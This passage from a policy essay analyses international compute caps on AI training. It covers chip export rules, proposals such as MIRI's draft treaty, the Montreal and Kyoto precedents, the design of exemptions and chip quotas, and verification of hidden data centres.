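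Republicans in Congress took up both arguments. Senator Roger Wicker and colleagues sent a letter asking the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule (*Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). They complained that Israel was outside the top tier, according to the Deccan Herald (2025). A House letter published by Representative McCormick pointed out that the middle tier included NATO allies and EU members.

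When the Bureau announced the rescission, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Sikorski had discussed the matter with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and believed Rubio had listened.

However, the grievances probably made only a small difference. If they had been the main problem, Washington could have moved Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel into the top group, which is roughly what the Carnegie Endowment recommended. Instead, officials considered replacing the tiers with agreements between governments. Freifeld reported in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* that this could make chips a stronger bargaining tool in trade talks. American companies opposed the rule and the new president wanted leverage, so the administration would very likely have dropped it even if the excluded countries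 had not complained. Their complaints gave the administration a diplomatic reason to do so.

The next US proposal was less generous to close allies. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but it withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the draft would also have tied foreign purchases to investment in the United States. Requiring approval for every country would have removed the formal ranking, but American officials could still have chosen which countries to favour.

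### A cap with an exempt laboratory

Several researchers have proposed limits on training itself. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international institution to develop advanced AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Its member states would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI and share the benefits equitably among themselves. The proposal did not cover political feasibility or the rules for enforcing the ban.

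Miotti and Akash Wasil would let only MAGIC train models above 10^24 operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals. Other developers could train models below that limit, but would have to meet a separate set of requirements once they passed a lower threshold. A related draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would establish a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

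Tolga Bilge's stricter proposal would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models using more than 10^23 operations, and would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from using more than 2.5 × 10^25. The laboratory could therefore use up to 250 times as much computation to train a model as anyone else.

An exempt laboratory might cause less resentment than an exempt country, because every member could claim a share in it. Much would depend on who hired its staff, where its computers were and who could use its models. A state with no AI companies might gain from this, since it would get access to the models by agreeing not to do research it wasn't already doing. The United States and China would give up much more, and each would worry that the other controlled the laboratory.

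The review also describes a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that would set limits by level of risk instead of number of operations. A joint laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could go beyond an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Governments would have to agree on how to measure risk. The review itself recommends a treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold and let national AI safety institutes pause development. This treaty would not fix an upper limit on compute either.

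### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a cap with no exempt laboratory. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three thresholds:

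| Activity | Threshold | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 operations | Monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Prohibition |
| Further training of a model that already exists | 10^23 operations | Prohibition |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the prohibition would stop developers from training even a new model of that size. The Diffusion Rule let a buyer order 1,700 H100s without a licence, and that many chips could reach the limit in about 17 days.

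MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^22 operations would take about a week on 16 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it would take about 18 days, and a run at the prohibited level would take about five years on the same chips. Very small clusters therefore pose little threat to the cap unless their owners can secretly combine them.

The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so they would restrict only large modifications. This would effectively exempt existing models and favour the countries and companies that already have them. A late entrant could not legally use more computing power to train a model that matches them. It also could not easily catch up through better methods, because the draft restricts research into more efficient algorithms. The naval treaties likewise let each power keep ships it already had, but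 those battleships aged, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights indefinitely.

Withdrawal from a cap on training compute would be harder to manage than withdrawal from the NPT, which requires three months' notice. A state that left with 100,000 H100s still in its data centres could pass 10^24 training operations in about seven hours. A notice period would protect the other members only if they could use it to secure the state's chips or persuade the state to stay.

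Governments would probably also try to exempt military systems from a compute cap, as the EU's AI Act does for systems used exclusively for military purposes. If they succeeded, the cap would restrict companies but not the military projects that rival governments feared most.

### The proposals of 2026

Political leaders and AI companies have recently talked more about pacing AI development than about capping compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposal would slow the leading developers without capping the size of their models.

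Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a different kind of limit on 30 November, according to The Next Web. AI developers would agree on how far their systems could exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that developers could easily game this measure.

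This cap on ability would treat late entrants better than MIRI's draft would, because the leading developers would reach each limit first and the others could catch up while the leaders waited. Developers that publish their weights might do worse, because they can't withdraw a model or add safeguards to every copy after releasing it.

Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. He called for negotiations and did not propose a cap on training compute.

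Talks between the United States and China have not produced one either. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

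| Proposal | Is it a compute cap? | Who would get better terms | Who would have most reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes, outside the joint facility | The facility and the states that control it | Existing leaders, and members with little say in the facility |
| MIRI's draft | Yes | Owners of existing models | Late entrants, and people who modify open-weight models |
| Amodei's legislation | No | Developers behind the frontier or outside American law | Leading American companies |
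| Altman and Brockman's limits | No, a cap on ability | Developers that can demonstrate safeguards | Open-weight developers |
| Guterres's framework | No | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

### Demands for equal access

China regularly calls for equal access to AI in its diplomacy. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and a year later China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

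China is the main target of American chip controls, so it would benefit from the equality it recommends. An agreement like the one MIRI proposes would test China's commitment to equality, because China would be one of the two leading members and would keep models that most countries could not legally match.

Middle powers have usually asked for access to AI rather than a right to train the largest models. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including France, India and China, endorsed a statement that listed wider access to AI among its priorities. The United States and Britain did not sign.

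European governments have focused on their own access. According to the state-owned China Daily (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department, and the suspension affected users in Europe and elsewhere. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She and Šefčovič had said almost the same thing about chips 17 months earlier.

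## How a compute cap could handle exemptions

An agreement to limit AI training could cap the computation used to train any one model, the number of chips each party may hold, or both. A party exempt from the cap on computation could build models that the others had agreed not to build. The others might resent a party that was allowed more chips, but they could accept this more easily because it would only let that party do more of what everyone is allowed to do.

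### A ceiling of 10^26 operations

Take a ceiling of $10^{26}$ operations per model. It falls within the range of $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found when they compared proposals for international agreements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that auditors could use to work out how much computation a cloud company's customer has done:

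$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}.$$

At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. There are $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds in 100 days, so the number of H100s that would reach the ceiling in that time is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 29{,}000.$$

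A developer with ten times as many chips would need only ten days. Inspectors would have to check how long the chips ran, as well as count them, to tell whether anyone had passed the ceiling.

Newer chips can match the computing power of 29,000 H100s with fewer units. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts their computing power at 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU, so about 11,600 TPUs could do the work of 29,000 H100s. A quota therefore has to count H100-equivalents, as the Diffusion Rule in effect did, instead of chips.

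### Dividing the chips among three blocs

In this example, three blocs hold a million H100-equivalents between them. Bloc A has 720,000, bloc B has 100,000 and bloc C has 180,000. A and B roughly match the real shares of the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. C represents everyone else, treated as one bloc for simplicity. The ceiling of $10^{26}$ applies to every model in every bloc, and the blocs disagree only about chips.

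| Scheme | A | B | C | A's holding as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap per developer, at the start | 720,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 | 7.2 |
| Frozen shares, permanently | 720,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 | 7.2 |
| Converging shares, year 5 | 527,000 | 217,000 | 257,000 | 2.4 |
| Converging shares, year 10 | 333,000 | 333,000 | 333,000 | 1 |

Under an equal cap per developer, the cap is the only limit, and anyone may buy more chips. A could train 24 models of the maximum size at once and B could train three, so A's developers could try far more ideas and serve many more customers. B could catch up by buying chips, but if A restricted chip exports, as the United States does, the result would be close to frozen shares, even though the rule looked equal.

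Frozen shares reward whoever bought the most chips before the reference date. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips, and frozen shares would give them another reason to do it. The blocs would also have to agree on what each of them already held, and they could easily disagree because the number of smuggled chips is so uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

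With converging shares, each bloc's share would move towards a third in equal yearly steps. If the total stayed at a million, A would have to give up about 39,000 chips a year. If the total grew by 8% a year, A could keep all its chips, because a third of the final 2.16 million would be 720,000. Growth of 8% would still be a severe restriction by current standards, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A third each is an arbitrary target, and a bloc with more people would probably argue for shares by population.

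To apply the threshold model to these schemes, suppose that B considers another bloc exempt if that bloc is allowed more than three times as much compute as B, and that B leaves once one bloc is exempt or gone. C leaves once two blocs are exempt or gone. A gains most from the others' restraint and stays unless it is alone. Frozen shares fail immediately because A counts as exempt, so B leaves, C follows, and A is left alone.

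Under the equal cap, the result depends on whether B compares rules or holdings. If B compares rules, nobody is exempt and everyone stays. If it compares holdings, A is as exempt as under frozen shares until B has bought another 140,000 chips.

Under convergence, A's allowance falls below three times B's by the end of the fourth year. Until then, B would have to judge the agreement by its schedule instead of its current terms, and it would stay only if it believed that A would keep to the schedule. The blocs could avoid this early risk of B leaving by starting at 60%, 20% and 20%, but A would then lose a sixth of its chips on the first day. A gets its most favourable years first and could withdraw later, when the cuts began to harm it, so the assumption that A stays is least plausible in that period.

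A fixed limit on computation would also weaken over ten years, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match today's $10^{26}$ model after ten years with about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which one H100 could perform in 50 days. The parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling or restrict research, as Barnett proposes. Otherwise, B would receive its promised third long after the chips had stopped mattering in the way the negotiators expected.

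### The Montreal Protocol's grace period

Governments have made delayed equality work at least once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had to cut first, while developing countries could increase their use during a grace period, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) explains. Developing countries needed the time to find money and introduce alternatives, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*.

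The Montreal Protocol gave ten extra years to comply to any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year, rather than naming the countries that qualified. These countries had to freeze their use of CFCs from July 1999 and end it almost completely by 2010.

The grace period alone wasn't enough for China and India, which joined in 1991 and 1992, after the existing members had agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Compensation seems to have worked here much as the lost-sales explanation predicts. By late 2014 the fund had provided more than $3 billion, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. The fund still needs refilling, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that governments spent part of a meeting this summer on what it will need for 2027 to 2029. Every UN member has joined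 the protocol.

Its members also granted exemptions to rich countries. Those countries' ban on the pesticide methyl bromide took effect in 2005, but a government could ask to keep using it for crops that had no practical alternative. The members jointly approved each country's amount for each year. The United States received by far the largest, about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, and the dispute over these requests led the members to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. But no country left, the amounts shrank almost every year, and by 2017 the United States had no such exemption. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for anyone drafting a compute cap, because the exemption went to the most powerful member and still ended.

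It also helped that the protocol barred trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and that chemical companies such as DuPont were developing substitutes to sell instead. With these substitutes, countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, but they might have no comparable substitute for the largest AI models.

The grace period also did limited harm, because a few more years of CFC use in poorer countries added only modestly to a problem that had built up over decades. But a single AI model above the ceiling might be the danger that a compute cap was meant to prevent. A grace period for AI should therefore let poorer parties expand their chip holdings faster than others, without letting anyone exceed the ceiling.

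### Kyoto's exemption without an end date

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse-gas emissions but exempted developing countries, including China, without specifying when their limits would begin. Biniaz recalls in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that five months before governments adopted the protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any agreement that bound developed countries but not developing ones.

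The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) objects to a "disparity of treatment", but also lists possible job losses, trade disadvantages and higher energy prices for Americans. A later resolution, in the Florida Senate's *Senate Bill 2032*, called the exemption an unfair competitive imbalance that could move industry to developing countries. The lost-sales explanation fits both resolutions at least as well as resentment does.

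The resolution also demanded that developing countries accept limits "within the same compliance period". Read strictly, that demand would have ruled out the ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate had approved with no opposing votes in 1988. So senators could accept unequal terms when the cost was low. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued similarly in 2007 that, on the official estimates of the time, the ozone controls were worth it for the United States even if it acted alone, whereas Kyoto would have cost the country far more than it gained. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

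Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol but withdrew in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said the treaty couldn't work because it didn't cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China (DW, *Quitting Kyoto*, 2011). He also told parliament that the withdrawal formalised the government's position since 2006 that it would not implement the treaty (IISD, a Canadian research institute, 2011). Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level (Toronto Star, *Hitting Bottom*, 2011), but they were more than 35% above it (AFP, *Canada's Kyoto withdrawal under fire from China*, 2011). Kent put the cost of complying at $13.6 billion (Physics Today, *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol*, 2011).

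The best explanation for Canada's withdrawal is that the exemption was a pretext, because the government had decided years earlier not to comply. But the exemption made that decision much easier to defend. Japan and Russia also refused new commitments, although neither repudiated the treaty as Canada did, according to Mail & Guardian's *Canada pulls out of Kyoto Protocol* (2011). Kent said that Kyoto's coverage had fallen from almost 30% of global emissions to less than 13% (International Business Times' *Canada Out of Kyoto Protocol, Cites Failure of Climate Change Treaty*). A treaty can evidently lose most of its effect even when only one member leaves.

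The Montreal and Kyoto protocols differ in too many ways to show that an end date and a fund explain their different outcomes. For the leading AI powers, a compute cap also looks more like Kyoto than Montreal, because they would give up a lot and watch exempt rivals catch up.

### Terms that could make exemptions tolerable

An exemption is harder to call favouritism if it applies to any party that meets a criterion, rather than to named parties. The blocs could agree that any party with fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents may expand to that level. B and C would both qualify, and so would any later member below the threshold. Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted general criteria of this kind when India applied to join. The blocs would lose some control over who benefits, since a country that the others distrust may meet the criterion. Governments can also write a criterion that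 only one country could ever satisfy, but other countries would still see it as favouritism.

Expiry dates on exemptions give members who lack an exemption a reason to wait. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends ending a compute limit after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two years. This would also protect parties whose view of the danger changes. But Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the time preparing for a burst of training. A five-year limit would also suit A in the convergence scheme, because A could refuse to renew it at a point when A had more than twice as many chips as B. An exemption should therefore expire well before the agreement does.

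COCOM's secrecy let exporters suspect favouritism that nobody could confirm or rule out. Publishing who holds an exemption, how large it is and when it ends would deal with unfounded suspicions. But every other member could then ask for something specific, as the naval powers did when Japan kept its extra battleship. Governments would also resist publishing details of military sites, where they might most want exemptions. Publishing an exemption for 29,000 of A's chips would not make it safe. The exemption would cover only 4% of A's holdings, but inside a closed military site those chips could train a model at the ceiling every 100 days, or one well above it in a year.

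Requiring collective approval stops the leading state from exempting itself alone, but how much this constrains it depends on the voting rule. For some early decisions, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) required approval by two-thirds of the members voting, who also had to account for two-thirds of consumption. If the blocs used the same rule with chips in place of consumption, A could block any decision, even one that B and C both supported, and would need only one of them to approve an exemption for itself. The protocol's members later replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. A compute agreement could similarly require separate majorities of large and small chip holders, though decisions would be slower and occasionally deadlocked.

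Money and transferable quotas could compensate those who got less. The same protocol lets one member transfer part of its production allowance to another if their combined total stays within the limit and they notify the treaty's secretariat. A could likewise transfer chip quota to C, permanently or for a few years. A could also afford to compensate B. The 140,000 chips that B needs to reach a third of A's holding would cost about $4.2 billion, at roughly $30,000 for an H100. That is more than the $3 billion that the Multilateral Fund had provided by late 2014, but small for an industry in which one developer, Anthropic, spends close to $40 billion a year on computing. However, helping B would strengthen A's main rival, so compensation of this kind is much more likely to reach C.

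Access to finished models is a smaller concession. A could promise C's hospitals and companies the same models at the same price as its own, without increasing anyone's capacity to train. This would satisfy members that mainly fear falling behind economically. It would do little for B, which worries about depending on A, and Europeans have seen this year that an American order can cut off access overnight. A could reduce that fear by letting C run the models on its own territory, but then A would have to trust C to protect the weights from theft.

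Penalties for leaving have the opposite weakness. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that countries should refuse to trade in AI products and chips with states that failed an international certification, and the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did something similar. Losing access to chips would be a serious threat to B, which imports most of them. A designs its own chips and could largely ignore the penalty, but it would also be the most dangerous member to lose. Its 720,000 chips could reach the ceiling in about four days, and in 100 days they could perform $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, 25 times the ceiling. Such a penalty would keep some members in, but it would also give B another inequality to complain about.

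Short exemptions that the members approve together have the best record, as with methyl bromide. Smaller states would benefit most from criteria and access. Even with all these terms, exempting a single party from the ceiling would be unreasonable, so the drafters should limit exemptions to chip quotas and to a jointly run laboratory, if there is one.

### Suspicions that inspectors could settle

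A member that wrongly suspects another of cheating may leave an agreement that everyone is keeping. Good verification could prevent this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a party described its declared computing accurately and that it has no undeclared computing.

They describe six ways of doing this, which could back each other up:

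- security features inside the chips
- taps on the data that passes between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Baker and colleagues think clever cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary physical inspections as already usable, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

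Hidden sites are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. But if the owner tries to conceal the site, satellite searches can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000. A run at the ceiling takes 29,000 for 100 days, which falls within that range, so B could be honest and still unable to prove that it had no such site. If algorithms improve threefold each year, about 1,100 H100s will be enough to match the same model after three years, and a site of that size looks much like any other air-conditioned building.

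The ozone treaty had an advantage over a compute cap because banned chemicals drift across borders, where anyone with the right instruments can detect them, while a secret training run gives outsiders nothing similar to measure. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. A year later another team traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, and no member left the treaty or resumed production in protest.

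Verification can also create grievances. Inspectors who toured the three blocs would produce an authoritative record of how many more chips A had and which of its buildings were closed to them. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken an agreement. Members may conclude that breaking the rule is common and carries little shame, or they may learn of a specific threat and break the rule to protect themselves. In their studies of nuclear programmes, American leaders kept quiet about violations they thought they couldn't reverse and that might lead other countries to follow.

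An approved exemption isn't a violation, so the first of these effects should be weaker. The second doesn't depend on legality. If B discovers that A has an exempt military cluster, it will still worry about what the cluster can do.

The monitoring equipment may seem unfair. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the problems with security features inside chips. In the example, A designs most of the chips, so B would be relying on A's hardware to monitor B, and perhaps A. West Germany and Japan made a milder complaint of this kind about nuclear inspections. Separate monitoring devices that both sides had examined would help.

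Establishing the facts wouldn't settle every dispute. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) studied how the American public and diplomats from around the world react when governments answer accusations of breaking international law. According to a summary by PoliSciData, an international body could effectively rebut a simple denial, but it could only partly undo the effect of an excuse, such as a claim about special circumstances. The scenarios involved military aggression and human rights, so the result may not carry over exactly to exemptions from a compute cap. But disputes about exemptions are mostly about excuses. Even if inspectors establish that A has 29,000 chips in a closed site, A and B will still disagree about whether A deserves to have them.

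A partial answer is to publish the exemptions and keep the inspection data confidential. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson argue that states share more sensitive information with international bodies that can keep it secret. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, which they expect to be central for military uses of AI. Members would know what each was allowed to do and would rely on inspectors to confirm that nobody was doing more. The arrangement would therefore depend on the inspectors' reputation for treating all members alike.

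### The case that fairness matters little

Someone who thinks power decides whether agreements last could accept all of this and still say it doesn't matter. On this view, an agreement lasts only as long as the strongest states gain from it and can punish the rest. Kyoto supports this argument fairly well. The United States stayed out because joining was expensive, and no member had the means to make it join or to make Canada stay.

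Work on AI agreements supports it too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when a state that is winning a race for advanced AI would agree to stop. A simplified version of their reasoning shows what is at stake. Suppose A values an equal agreement at 1 and winning the race at 1.5, and values losing or a catastrophe at nothing. If A has an 80% chance of winning and the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, then racing is worth

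$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.2) \times 1.5 = 0.96,$$

and A should sign. If its chance of winning is 90%, racing is worth 1.08, and A should refuse unless the others make the agreement worth more to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions. Those concessions would make the terms less equal, so a fair agreement might be one that the leader never signs.

In the same calculation, resentment matters much less than fear of a catastrophe. If A raised its estimate of a catastrophe from 20% to 40%, racing at a 90% chance of winning would be worth 0.81, and A would sign an equal agreement without any concession. A convincing scare might therefore do more for a compute cap than all the remedies above.

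Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a small number of states that refused to comply. Finke assumes a less favourable case in which no party can shut down another's computers, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Fairness matters in this case because a state loses less reputation by leaving an agreement that others already regard as rigged, so unequal terms would weaken the main incentive to comply.

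Inspectors also depend on cooperation that no treaty can fully compel. They need staff to report violations, and they need governments to share intelligence and let them in promptly. A government that feels cheated can do all of this slowly without breaking any rule.

The power-based view is probably right about whether A and B sign and whether either leaves. It is less convincing about the dozens of states inside C, which would both gain and lose from a cap and whose governments could decide either way. Someone trying to hide a cluster could do so most easily in these states' data centres and ports. A and B could coerce a few of them, but it would be easier to give them terms they were willing to defend.

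### Where export-control evidence fits badly

Most of the evidence about COCOM and the chip controls concerns governments that stopped their companies from selling something. An exporter usually finds out when it loses an order to an exempt rival, so complaints from exporters alerted governments to problems with little effort on the governments' part. Nobody loses an order when a rival trains a model in secret, so a compute cap would have to rely on inspections instead.

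A government can also estimate how much a ban has cost ASML in lost orders, and another government could in principle cover the loss. The harm to B from facing a more capable rival is harder to estimate because it depends on what the rival does with its model, and B may not find out until it is too late to ask for compensation.

The easiest way to calm exporters was to let all of them use the same exemption, as happened with COCOM's better terms for China and with nuclear sales to India. A compute cap could not do this, because letting everyone exceed the limit on training would abolish it.

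A compute cap would also change the leading state's position. Under export controls, Washington had power over partners that relied on it for parts and defence. Under a cap, the leading state would itself be restricted, and its most important partner would be its main rival, which has no alliance with it to lose. South Korea's and the Netherlands' patience with Washington's exemptions is therefore poor evidence of how patient China would be. The naval treaties are a closer comparison on this point.

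Export-control coalitions also had time to fix problems. COCOM members argued for years about individual items on the control list, and China needed many years to make use of the machines it bought. A bloc could exceed a compute cap before the other members had even met to discuss the violation.
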